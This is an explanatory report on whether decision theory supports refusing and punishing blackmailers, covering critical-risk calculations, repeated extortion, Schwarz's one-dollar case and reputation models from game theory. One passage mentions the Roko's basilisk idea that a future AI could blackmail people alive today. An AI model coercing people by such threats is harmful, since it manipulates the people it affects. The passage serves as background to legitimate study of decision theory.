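# Refusing and Punishing Blackmailers: Whether Decision Theory Endorses the Common Rules

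## What blackmail is and what the two rules say

In decision theory, blackmail is any threat to harm someone unless that person meets a demand, where the threatener would rather not carry out the threat. This includes a kidnapper's ransom note and a raider's demand for tribute, as well as a threat to reveal a guilty secret. The legal term is narrower and mostly covers threats of disclosure. Legal scholars have argued about why asking for money and revealing a truth are each lawful but criminal when combined. Decision theory studies what it is rational to choose, and game theory studies cases where the result also depends on what someone else chooses. The common-sense rules are never to pay a blackmailer and to make the blackmailer regret asking, but it is not obvious that any theory of rational choice supports them.

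In an ordinary case of blackmail, Alice has letters that would make Bob lose a promotion worth $10,000 if his employer saw them. She writes to him that she will post them on Friday unless he pays her $1,000. Posting them would gain her nothing and cost her about $500 in trouble and risk. The sums come from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on when threats work, in which Alice instead has a button that would wipe out Bob's savings.

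### The game and its payoffs

The game has three moves. Alice decides whether to threaten Bob. If she does, Bob pays or refuses. Then Alice either carries out the threat or drops it. The core of this scheme dates back at least to *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the printed version of a March 1959 lecture. There, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. Ellsberg's subject was diplomacy, and he treated blackmail and deterrence as two names for coercion.

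Measured from where each of them stood before the letter, the outcomes are these:

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays, Alice keeps quiet | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice posts the letters | −$500 | −$10,000 |

(Alice could also take the money and post the letters anyway, but that would cost her $500 for no gain. Bob has more reason to fear that she will keep them and ask again.)

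This is blackmail because of how Alice and Bob rank the outcomes. Bob would most like to be left alone, but he would rather pay than have the letters disclosed. Alice would most like the money, but if she cannot have it, she would rather do nothing than post the letters. If a newspaper had offered her $2,000 for the letters, she would rather sell them than do nothing, and she would be inviting Bob to outbid the newspaper. However, the line between a threat and a hard bargain depends on what would have happened without the threat, which is itself disputed.

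Alice's ranking also gives her a problem, because once Bob has refused, posting the letters loses her $500 and gains her nothing. If both of them knew that she would do what suited her best on Friday, Bob would refuse, Alice would foresee his refusal, and she would never write. Ellsberg thought that carrying out a threat is usually bad for the threatener, even irrational, so threats are inherently somewhat implausible and the threatener must find a way to make them believable. Bob's response depends on how far he believes Alice, so it might help her to have a reputation for spite, or to post one of the milder letters on Wednesday to show that she means it.

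Throughout this report, D is the sum demanded and L is the harm threatened. In Bob's case, D is $1,000 and L is $10,000, so the demand-to-harm ratio, D/L, is 0.1. If the ratio were above 1, paying would be worse for Bob than the disclosure, and the threat would give him no reason to pay. The lower the ratio, the harder it is to see why anyone in Bob's place should refuse.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well, and Alice's letter meets them all. She has more to gain ($1,000) than to lose ($500). Carrying out the threat would hurt Bob twenty times as much as it would hurt her. And Bob has little to gain by refusing compared with what he risks, since he saves $1,000 if she backs down and loses a further $9,000 if she does not. That last comparison gives the same information as D/L. The essay also points out that, on the payoffs alone, the situation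 has the structure of a bargain over gains from trade, because both parties do better if Bob pays than if Alice posts the letters. But the resemblance holds only by comparison with the worst outcome, which is a possibility because Alice threatened it.

### The refusal rule and the punishment rule

The refusal rule is never to give in to a blackmailer. Its best-known statement in English is probably Rudyard Kipling's poem about Dane-geld, the money that English rulers paid Viking raiders to go away. The poem first appeared in July 1911, in a history of England that Kipling wrote with C. R. L. Fletcher. In his notes to *Dane-geld*, Keating (2005) equates paying Dane-geld with giving in to a blackmailer. He writes that the phrase was in use long before 1911 and recalls that people in the 1930s applied it to Britain's appeasement of Germany.

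In the Kipling Society's text of *Dane-geld*, the proper answer to a demand is that "we never pay", "no matter how trifling the cost". In the terms used above, Kipling's rule holds however small D/L becomes. His reasons are that the Dane comes back once he has been paid, and that a nation that pays tempts others. Both concern what happens after the payment, not whether paying costs more than refusing on the day. The poem doesn't address the harder question of whether the rule still holds when nobody will come back and nobody else will hear of the payment.

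The other famous expression is the Duke of Wellington's. In December 1824 the pornographer Joseph Stockdale informed him that the memoirs of the courtesan Harriette Wilson were about to appear, with anecdotes about him that it would be "most desirable to withhold". Wellington is traditionally said to have replied "Publish and be damned". Cathcart (1994), in *When Wellington said publish and be damned*, observes that no copy in Wellington's hand survives, but sees no reason to doubt the words. Stockdale did publish, and the memoirs went through 31 editions in a year. They compared the Duke, in his evening dress, to a rat-catcher, but his reputation did not suffer and he later became prime minister. The story supports the refusal rule, but partly because L turned out to be much smaller than Stockdale's letter implied, which a victim in a more fragile position could not have counted on.

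Under the punishment rule, you also make blackmailers worse off for having tried, even if this makes you worse off too. This rule is separate from the refusal rule, and the table shows why someone might want both. If Bob refuses and Alice lets the matter drop, she ends up exactly where she began. She has lost nothing by trying, so she may as well try someone else, or try Bob again later.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a numerical example of punishment in which Bob has a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If Bob is certain to press it when Alice carries out her threat, the game is the same as one in which he has no button and her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. She now has five times as much to lose as before, and the harm to Bob is only 4.4 times the harm to her, down from twenty. The threat therefore looks much less attractive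 to Alice, provided she believes that Bob has the button and will press it.

That is retaliation for harm done. The essay also mentions a stronger policy, the punishment rule proper, under which the victim punishes the threat itself, even if the threatener never follows through, to deter others. If Bob would press the button on receiving any such letter, then writing one leaves Alice at least $1,000 worse off, even if he also pays her. But pressing the button costs Bob $1,000, the same amount she demanded, so once the letter arrives, punishing her is no cheaper than paying her. If the punishment angers her into posting the letters, he ends up much worse off than if he had paid.

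Many people think one ought to follow both rules, but in practice people follow them unevenly. Wellington also threatened to sue "if such trash is published", but Cathcart reports that he then issued no writ, so he followed the punishment rule only in words. (Libel suits from other people soon ruined Stockdale.) Wilson claimed that some of the men she named had been grateful for the chance to buy their way out. Governments differ too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the United States has a public policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. According to the New World Encyclopedia, the Italian government paid $1 million in October 2004 for two hostages in Iraq. The Rome newspaper *La Repubblica* wrote that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and a columnist in the *Daily Mirror* answered with Kipling.

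### What it would mean for a theory to endorse a rule

The question of whether decision theory supports these rules comes from a discussion on the community blog Less Wrong about whether a future AI could blackmail people alive today. *Roko's basilisk* recounts that a user called Roko put forward this idea there in 2010. In a comment under his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger wrote that if humans often follow the two rules, and "if normative decision theory says they're right to do so", then the possibility of blackmailable agents matters less in practice.

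"Right to do so" can mean several things, and a good deal of the disagreement about blackmail comes from people meaning different ones.

Endorsing a rule may mean that each act it requires is right. On this reading, when Bob receives the letter, refusing is the best thing he can do at that moment, given everything he knows, including that Alice has already written. This is the most demanding form of endorsement, because a single case in which paying is clearly better is enough to defeat a rule that says "never".

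Or it may mean that the disposition is right, in that people do better by being the sort who refuse, whatever one thinks of the individual refusals. A quick temper, for example, may be worth having for somebody whom others often try to push around, even if half the outbursts are mistakes. Similarly, one can hold that known refusers do better because they get fewer blackmail letters, but that a refuser who does get one makes things worse for himself by refusing. This position is consistent but somewhat uncomfortable, since it amounts to recommending a character that will sometimes choose badly.

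The weakest reading is that the rule is a good approximation. The right answer may vary with D, L and the chance that Alice is bluffing, but Bob is frightened, he has only until Friday, and most of what he knows about that chance comes from Alice. He may therefore do better by following a flat rule than by calculating. A theory that endorses the rule in this way must still allow exceptions, and it then matters how common they are and whether Bob could recognise one.

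The answer depends on the theory as well as on the sense of "endorse". Three approaches matter most here.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Alice's letter has already arrived, and nothing Bob does now can change that. So he compares all the future effects of paying with those of refusing, including what other would-be blackmailers will learn about him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a blackmailer who strictly follows CDT, as Alice might, may be unable to commit to a threat that she would be worse off carrying out, in which case her victims could ignore her, but that a victim who follows CDT would give in to a threat that was credible enough.

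According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. EDT differs from CDT when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose that Alice has sent the same letter to Bob's twin, who reasons exactly as Bob does, and that Bob cares what happens to his twin. If Bob refuses, he learns that his twin is almost certainly refusing too. This counts in Bob's decision under EDT but not under CDT, because his refusal does not cause his twin's. Before any letter comes, learning that he is a refuser would also be good news for Bob if Alice is a fair judge of character, because it would be evidence that she is less likely to send him one. Once he has the letter, refusing can no longer give him that good news.

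Under policy selection, an agent chooses a whole plan of responses to possible situations and judges it from the standpoint of not yet knowing which situation will arise. Updateless decision theory (UDT) works this way. Bob compares "pay if threatened" with "refuse if threatened". If Alice can tell which plan he has and threatens only people who would pay, the first plan costs him $1,000 and the second costs him nothing, because the threat never comes. Under UDT, Bob would then refuse even if a threat unexpectedly arrived, and he might disregard evidence that it is credible. This depends on Alice being able to tell which plan Bob has and taking it into account. If she threatens everyone and always posts the letters of those who refuse, the plan to refuse costs him $10,000.

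## The case for paying when paying costs less

Under act-by-act reasoning, Bob takes the past as it is when Alice's demand arrives. He may wish that the letters had never existed or that he were known for never paying, but he can't change either by Friday. He compares what will happen if he pays with what will happen if he refuses, and chooses whichever is better. People reason this way about most losses. A driver whose car the city has towed pays the fee if the car is worth more than the fee, rather than abandoning it because towing firms might spare drivers who never pay.

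CDT gives this advice directly, and EDT usually gives it too, except in cases like that of Bob's twin.

### The critical risk

Let p be the chance, in Bob's judgement, that Alice posts the letters if he refuses. Refusing then costs him p × L on average, and paying costs him D, so paying costs less when p is greater than D/L. If Alice demands $1,000 and Bob would lose $10,000 if she posted the letters, the threshold is 10%. Bob should pay if he puts the chance at 30%, because refusing would cost him $3,000 on average, but not if he puts it at 5%, because refusing would then cost him only $500 on average.

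This assumes that one payment ends the matter, that nobody else hears of it, and that Bob minds losing $10,000 ten times as much as losing $1,000. The last assumption is easy to correct. If Bob would also lose his house by losing the promotion, L is larger than $10,000 and he should pay at a lower p.

The rule comes from Ellsberg's 1959 lectures, which opened with *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. Casselman writes in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* that Ellsberg hints at the calculation throughout the series and gives the details in the fourth lecture. Casselman illustrates it by scoring the damage to a victim as 0 if he refuses and goes unpunished, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he refuses and is punished. The victim should then comply if the chance of punishment is above D/L, which here is 20/100, or one in five.

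Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". He defined it formally in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a paper on nuclear war, where the choice is between waiting and striking first. The Soviet Union's payoff is v₁₁ if neither side attacks, v₂₁ if it strikes first, and v₁₂ if the United States does. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between striking and waiting, and it equals (v₁₁ − v₂₁)/(v₁₁ − v₁₂). The numerator is how much worse the precaution is than being left in peace, and the denominator is how much worse the feared event is. In the blackmail case, paying replaces striking and refusing replaces waiting, so the numerator becomes D and the denominator becomes L.

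Alice can therefore make up for a weak threat by demanding less. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an online essay with the same Alice and Bob, observes that Bob might well pay $10, but that paying $9,000 would be almost as bad for him as the threat itself. The critical risks are 0.1% and 90% respectively. The essay uses a slightly different ratio, the cost of paying divided by the further loss from disclosure, or D/(L − D), and suggests that extortion works well only when this is below 1. The ratio is below 1 when the demand is less than half the harm, so a victim who thought disclosure as likely as not would pay.

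### Whether Alice would go through with it

Whether Bob should pay now depends on p, and the same reasoning that supports paying can equally support refusing. Game theorists usually estimate p by backward induction, which means working out what the last player to move would do and using the answer to settle the move before. Since posting the letters on Friday would only cost Alice money, she would drop the matter if Bob refused.

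*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) generalizes this point with a model in which the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if he pays. If carrying out the threat would leave her worse off, she cannot extract any money. In Bob's terms, p is zero, which is below D/L however small the demand, so he should refuse to pay even $1. He refuses because he expects her not to carry out the threat, rather than to discourage future demands, which was Kipling's reason.

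But Bob has to be very sure that Alice won't carry out her threat. The result assumes that he knows what she stands to gain and lose, and that she will do what suits her. A blackmailer can undermine either assumption. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible: binding yourself irrevocably, putting up forfeits that you lose if you back down, leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for you to do, or appearing irrational, as he thought Hitler did by actually being irrational. At a critical risk of 10%, Alice's threat can work even if she hasn't convinced Bob that she is spiteful, as long as he thinks that one in ten people who write such letters would carry out their threats out of spite.

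A bank robbery of December 1958, which Ellsberg used in his lecture, shows that a slight doubt about whether a threat is empty may be enough to make a victim pay. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a New York teller's ledge, with a note saying that it was acid and that she had two men with her. He gave her $3,420. The economics writer Tim Harford points out in *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column reprinted by InvestSMART, that a quick-thinking teller might have refused, since throwing the acid would only have brought her a longer prison sentence. When the police caught her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water.

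Even so, the teller's choice seems reasonable given what he knew. The money belonged to the bank, so D was close to zero for him, while L was an injury to his face. Almost any doubt about the woman's good sense was enough to justify paying, and her decision to rob a bank with a glass gave him some reason for doubt. Harford adds that banks responded by installing locks and alarms that staff could not override, so tellers, who lost little by paying, no longer had the choice.

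A threatener might also do what backward induction rules out for a more ordinary reason than spite or madness, such as anger. In a game from *Credible Threats* (2025), the first player can share, which gives him 7 and the second player 13, or he can grab. If he grabs, she can accept, which gives him 17 and her 3, or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. By backward induction, she accepts the 3, so he grabs. But suppose she has threatened to punish him, and both expect the threat to make a grab more frustrating for her. She may then prefer to punish, which would make her threat credible.

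Another reason is that Alice may have other victims. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an extortionist with twenty targets, who might want one of them to resist because carrying out that threat would make the other nineteen comply. If Alice has letters about nineteen other people, and posting Bob's persuades each of them to pay her $1,000, she spends $500 and collects $19,000. Since she could profit from posting, and Bob may not know how many other people she has written to, he would be unwise to treat p as zero.

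The law weakens the case for paying. Harford cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who pointed out that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal himself has a powerful counterthreat, which is to go to the police. Once Alice has posted the letters, Bob has nothing left to lose by reporting her, so by posting them she would risk prison as well as lose the $500. If he reports her at once, she risks a longer sentence by posting them. Act-by-act reasoning supports this sort of punishment, because it does Bob little harm and may protect him, but it doesn't support the punishment rule in general. If Bob can punish Alice only by pressing his button, then pressing it after the letters are out loses him another $1,000 and gains him nothing, unless somebody else is watching.

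### When the blackmailer comes back

Paying also may not end the blackmail, because Alice still has the letters, or copies of them, and can demand money again next year. Suppose that after each payment she returns a year later with the same demand with probability r, and that Bob values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If he pays every time, his expected cost is D/(1 − 0.9r), and the new threshold for p is that cost divided by L.

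| Chance that Alice returns after each payment | Expected cost of paying | Chance of disclosure above which Bob should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | $1,818 | 18% |
| 80% | $3,571 | 36% |
| 100% | $10,000 | 100% |

In the last row, Bob's payments add up to the full harm of disclosure, so he gains nothing by paying even if he is certain that Alice would post the letters. Her initial demand is a tenth of that harm, but it is only the first instalment. Planning to pay this year and refuse next year does not help him either, because refusing then would expose him to the same risk that he is paying to escape now. The thresholds are therefore the same under this plan.

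A blackmailer who means to return has some reason to start low. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) deals with corrupt officials who can raise their demands once a business has sunk money into a place. In its model, such an official can discount the first demand so that businesses still set up there, even though they know that more demands will follow. If the businesses can choose their technology, however, they turn to "fly-by-night" methods. Bob's setting is different, but he too should hesitate to assume that a small first demand means a small total cost.

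The prospect of making further demands can also keep a blackmailer quiet. In an earlier version of their paper, Shavell and Spier (1995) considered a threatener who would gain by carrying out the threat. Suppose a newspaper will give Alice $2,000 for the letters, and each year Bob decides whether to pay her before she decides whether to sell. If both know which year is the last, she will sell in that year no matter what he has paid, because no more money is coming from him. So he pays nothing in the last year, which gives her no reason to wait in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. She sells the letters at once and he never pays.

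If there is no last year, the payments can continue indefinitely. If Alice also has a discount factor of 0.9, then once she has taken this year's money, she values all later payments at nine times the annual sum. She will wait if that comes to at least $2,000, which requires about $222 a year. For Bob, the whole stream, including this year's payment, costs ten times the annual sum, so he will pay anything below $1,000 a year rather than lose $10,000 now. Between those figures he can buy her silence, but only one year at a time, and the arrangement lasts because Alice expects to collect again.

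These points are consistent with comparing consequences. A victim who reasons act by act and sees them will often refuse, and will refuse more often the more likely it is that the blackmailer is bluffing or will return. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same kind of correction for onlookers: if paying invites threats from other people, the true cost of meeting a $10,000 demand may be far more than $10,000. But the view still rejects a rule of never paying.

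### Schwarz's one-dollar case

Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed a paper on functional decision theory, describes a case in the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* where none of these reasons applies. It tests whether anything else supports the refusal rule. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay and that it would be insane not to.

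He also stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people will react. And you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal to future blackmailers.

The second stipulation removes reputation as a reason to refuse, and the word "once" removes the risk of repeat demands. The first is needed because if the blackmailer never made mistakes and threatened only people who would pay, no refuser would ever receive a threat. A commenter under Schwarz's post objected in 2019 that a refuser in his example is therefore a contradiction, and Schwarz replied that he had never meant the predictions to be certain. If the blackmailer can make mistakes, even a committed refuser can receive a demand for $1.

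The example also assumes that refusing leads to ruin, so p is close to 1, while D/L is tiny. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the critical risk is one in a million. A victim who suspected a bluff would have to be almost completely certain of it before refusing made sense.

Defenders of refusal say that people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. Schwarz grants that this may be true, but asks how it is relevant to somebody who has already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If a payer and a refuser face the same demand, the payer loses a dollar and the refuser loses everything. In a later comment, Schwarz states the broader principle that the circumstances that led to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. He would compare decision theories by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems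 came about.

Schwarz was criticising functional decision theory (FDT), which tells people to choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and which recommends refusing. He concedes that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises. Still, as a judgement about the single act, his verdict that the victim should pay is hard to reject. It is less clear how far it applies to a real victim, who can seldom be certain that the blackmailer will ask only once or that nobody else will ever try.

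### The cost of being known to pay

The view has a drawback, which Schwarz himself describes. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald refuses and exposes her, his secret comes out along with hers and both of them suffer, so he would do better to pay. Stormy can work this out too, which makes it in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her regardless of the damage to himself, she would leave him alone. Backward induction doesn't help Donald here, because the harm follows from his own refusal and Stormy has no threat to carry out afterwards that would harm her.

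Alice can make the same calculation when she decides whom to write to. Suppose that she would post the letters of anyone who refused. Someone sure to pay is worth $1,000 to her and someone sure to refuse costs her $500, so writing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of payment is better than one in three. A man known to pay whenever D is less than p × L is therefore an excellent target.

Alice also has no reason to stop at $1,000. If she persuades such a man that the chance of disclosure is even, he will pay up to $5,000, and if she persuades him that disclosure is certain, he will pay almost $10,000. At each price he is right that paying costs him less than refusing, and the more reliably he acts on this, the more she can safely ask.

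Schwarz accepts that Donald would be better off if he were irrational and Stormy knew it, and that across a population, selfish people who follow FDT may often do better than selfish people who follow CDT. But he doesn't think this makes it rational to refuse once Stormy has made the threat. His remedy is to give Donald enough pride that he would rather take Stormy down with him than pay, which changes what Donald wants but not how he chooses.

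## The case for refusing and punishing when others will hear of it

In Schwarz's one-dollar case, the victim is certain that nobody will ever blackmail him again, but few real victims can be certain of that. If other people hear how Bob answers Alice, his answer affects what they do next, and under CDT those effects count like any others. This supports refusing without a new theory of choice, but only if other people are watching and Bob has enough of a future to protect.

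### One refusal against a lifetime of payments

Suppose that Bob has many secrets, and that each year a different person finds one of them. If he pays this year, next year's blackmailer hears of it and demands D as well, and so on indefinitely. If he refuses, he suffers L once and everybody leaves him alone afterwards. Writing δ for his discount factor, the weight he gives to next year relative to this one, the cost of always paying is

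D + δD + δ²D + … = D/(1 − δ).

Bob loses less by refusing when L is less than D/(1 − δ), or equivalently when 1 − δ is less than D/L. The demand-to-harm ratio now limits how impatient Bob can be if refusing is to leave him better off.

If D is $1,000 and L is $10,000, the victim should refuse when his discount factor is above 0.9. If disclosure would cost him $1,000,000 instead, it has to be above 0.999. Someone who values a dollar next year at 90 cents would reach that threshold only if the demands came at least every three and a half days or so. The smaller the demand relative to the harm, the more patient or the more often threatened a victim must be for refusing to be worthwhile. This is awkward for Kipling, who wanted to refuse however trifling the demand.

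Some of the assumptions are biased against refusing. If blackmailers carry out only half their threats, the expected cost of refusing falls to $5,000, and a discount factor above 0.8 is enough to make refusing better than paying. A blackmailer who has been paid may also ask for more next time. If the demand grows by 5% a year, always paying costs Bob about $18,200 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with $10,000 for refusing.

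The assumption that one refusal deters all later blackmailers is much too favorable to refusing. If Bob has to refuse k blackmailers in a row before the rest believe he will refuse, and each of them exposes a different secret, his total loss from refusing is L(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). This is smaller than his loss from paying only if δᵏ is greater than 1 − D/L.

| Harm threatened for a $1,000 demand | Discount factor needed if one refusal is enough | If it takes three | If it takes ten |
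|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.933 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

With a discount factor of 0.95 and $10,000 at stake each time, Bob should refuse if one refusal convinces everyone, but pay if convincing them takes three. So it matters why anyone would conclude from one refusal that he will refuse again.

### Selten's chain store

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1974) found a reason to think they wouldn't. He imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and after each entry the store either accepts the newcomer or starts a price war that hurts them both. Intuitively, the store should fight the first few to deter the others.

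The same problem arises if Bob faces exactly 20 blackmailers, one after another, each of whom knows how he treated the earlier ones and has bound himself to carry out his threat. When the twentieth writes, there are no later blackmailers for Bob to deter. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so he pays. The twentieth blackmailer can work this out in advance, so he will send his threat no matter how Bob treated the others. Refusing the nineteenth therefore can't deter the twentieth, and Bob has no reason to refuse the nineteenth. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and all the way back to the first, so Bob pays all 20.

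Selten called the clash between this reasoning and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought that explaining what people really do would take a theory of limited rationality. In an MIT lecture, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) illustrates what is odd about the reasoning with a case in which there are 1,000 potential entrants and the store has fought each of the first 100. By this reasoning, the 101st should still enter, confident that the store will give in, even though that prediction has failed all 100 times.

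Removing the known last round stops the unravelling, but if the players know each other's payoffs and are patient enough, a wide range of outcomes is then stable. In some of them a refusal deters later blackmailers, and in others blackmailers ignore it and keep making threats. The inequality above gives the value of a reputation for refusing, but it gives no reason to expect that Bob can get one.

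### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, repaired the argument by dropping the assumption that the entrants are certain of the store's payoffs. The entrants think there is some small chance that the store always fights, whether because it enjoys fighting or for some other reason. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same idea in an article in the same journal issue. In the blackmail case, onlookers think there is a small probability p that Bob is stubborn and will refuse every demand. Otherwise he is ordinary and cares only about his losses. An ordinary Bob can then gain by acting as if he were stubborn.

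The result depends on b, the chance of refusal at which a threat stops being worth making. If the blackmailer gains D when Bob pays and loses c by carrying out the threat when Bob refuses, then b = D/(D + c). For Alice, who stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, b is two thirds. This matches the earlier calculation that she should write only if the chance of payment is better than one in three.

The last blackmailer knows that an ordinary Bob will pay, so he stays away only if p is greater than b. The second-to-last must also consider that an ordinary Bob might refuse him to look stubborn to the last. If an ordinary Bob always refused, the last blackmailer would learn nothing from a refusal. If an ordinary Bob never refused, a refusal would prove Bob stubborn, so an ordinary Bob would want to refuse after all. An ordinary Bob therefore refuses only often enough that a refusal raises the last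 blackmailer's estimate from p to b and leaves him undecided.

By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a refusal is the old estimate divided by the total chance of refusal, so that total chance must be p/b. The last blackmailer but one therefore stays away if p/b is greater than b, which means that p is greater than b². The same step repeated gives the general rule: a blackmailer with n rounds left, counting his own, stays away when

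p > bⁿ.

Because b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows. Kreps and Wilson note that when b is one half, a chance of one in a thousand keeps challengers away as long as more than ten rounds remain.

Suppose ten blackmailers each demand $6,000, threaten $10,000 of harm, and would lose $6,000 in legal trouble by carrying out the threat. Here b is one half. Everybody initially thinks there is one chance in ten that Bob is stubborn.

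| Blackmailer | Estimate needed to keep him away | What he does | Chance that an ordinary Bob would refuse him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,024 | Stays away | 100% |
| Sixth | 1 in 32 | Stays away | 100% |
| Seventh | 1 in 16 | Stays away | 78% |
| Eighth | 1 in 8 | Threatens | 33% |
| Ninth, if Bob refused the eighth | 1 in 4 | Threatens one time in three | 33% |
| Tenth, if Bob refused the eighth and ninth | 1 in 2 | Threatens one time in three | 0% |

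The first seven blackmailers never write, although Bob is probably ordinary and has never refused anyone. The eighth faces a 40% overall chance of refusal, so the blackmailer gains $1,200 on average by making the threat. If Bob refuses, the estimated probability that he is stubborn rises from one in ten to one in four. If he pays, everyone knows that he is ordinary, and he pays the last two as well. An ordinary Bob expects to lose $18,000 over the whole series, compared with $60,000 if everyone had been sure from the start that he was ordinary.

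The demand in this example is more than half the harm because the simple pattern in the last three rounds depends on that. In Bob's original case, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying, and each blackmailer who stays away saves him $1,000. In a series of ten, refusing the first could at best break even, by deterring the other nine. Kreps and Wilson note that deterrence also appears when a fight costs more than one deterred challenger is worth, but the series must be longer and the pattern at the end is less simple.

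In the fuller model, a store that discounts the future gives in to the very first challenger if its discount factor is below a cutoff, however many more challengers are waiting. In the terms used here, that cutoff is 1 − D/L, the same condition that came from the simple sum. The fuller model explains how a reputation can form, but Bob must be just as patient to want one.

Even less doubt about Bob can be enough to deter blackmailers. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that every blackmailer may privately know that Bob is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure the others know it. Each then fears that Bob will refuse him to protect his reputation with the rest. The unravelling requires everyone to know that Bob is ordinary, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end, which is unlikely in a loose collection of blackmailers.

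A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on what kind of odd behavior onlookers think possible. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the store always gives in would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson also had to set aside a strange equilibrium in which the store lets the second-to-last entrant in because fighting him would make the last entrant think the store weaker. They excluded it by assuming that fighting never lowers anyone's estimate of the chance that the store is tough. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about how people interpret defiance.

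### A patient victim and a stream of strangers

In a later theorem, the outcome depends much less on exactly what people suspect. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg 1989) studies one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen everything that happened before. The long-lived player's "Stackelberg strategy" is the fixed course of action he would most like to commit to publicly. If the opponents assign any positive probability to his being someone who always follows it, then as his discount factor approaches 1, he is sure of getting almost as much as if he really were committed. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only his own.

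The proof limits how many blackmailers can doubt that Bob will refuse. Suppose he always refuses, and blackmailers write to him only if they think the chance of refusal is below two thirds. Each refusal then multiplies their estimate of the probability that he always refuses by at least 1.5. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand can grow by that factor at most 17 times without passing 100%, so at most 17 blackmailers will ever write to him. This holds whatever other dispositions they thought he might have, as long as they thought he might always refuse.

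Seventeen refusals at $10,000 each are still expensive. If they all came in the first 17 years, refusing would beat paying $1,000 a year only with a discount factor above about 0.994. The theorem covers only very patient players, so it doesn't apply to a politician two years from retirement.

The original theorem covers games in which both sides move at once. Levine and Fudenberg caution that the result needs adjusting in other games, because different strategies can look the same. For example, someone who would pay looks the same as someone who would refuse until a demand arrives. This does Bob little harm, since he only wants to avoid demands.

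Bob has more to fear from a blackmailer who is as patient as he is and comes back every year. Kreps and Wilson's second model has a single challenger and a store, each unsure how tough the other is. Both keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even if it is almost certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run. If Alice wants a reputation for posting letters and Bob wants one for refusing, he may have to bear several disclosures before either gives in. Wolitzky describes games in which two long-lived players both build reputations as subtle and not well understood.

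A reputation can also wear out. Wolitzky presents a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson for cases where onlookers see the long-lived player's conduct only through noisy signals. Once they trust his reputation, he can lapse occasionally because they will attribute the bad signal to chance. But repeated lapses destroy the reputation in the long run. A known refuser who occasionally pays in secret to get rid of a nuisance would be following this pattern.

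A victim may also not last long enough to benefit. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, analyses games that the players' own actions can end permanently. Even a perfectly patient player must then discount the future, because he may not be there for it. If Bob has one chance in five each year of losing his position for good, whatever he does, he can give next year at most 0.8 of the weight he gives this year, and refusal is worthwhile only if D/L is above 0.2. Luo shows that under such conditions a reputation can be useless even when everyone sees exactly what the long-lived player does. It regains its full value if the chance of surviving is high enough and opponents who hold the same belief about him always act the same way.

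### Punishment as an investment

When nobody was watching, pressing the button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money cost Bob another $1,000 and gained him nothing. If others hear of it, the punishment may prevent future demands. Ending all demands from next year on would be worth δD/(1 − δ) to him, or $9,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. So pressing the button is worth the $1,000 if it raises the chance of ending the demands by more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points.

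Paying and then punishing may even be a cheaper way to build a reputation than refusing. Refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, because the letters come out. Paying and then pressing the button costs him only $1,000 more than paying alone. The family of a kidnapped child is in a similar position if it pays the ransom and then spends heavily on finding the kidnappers. The danger for Bob is that Alice may have kept copies of the letters.

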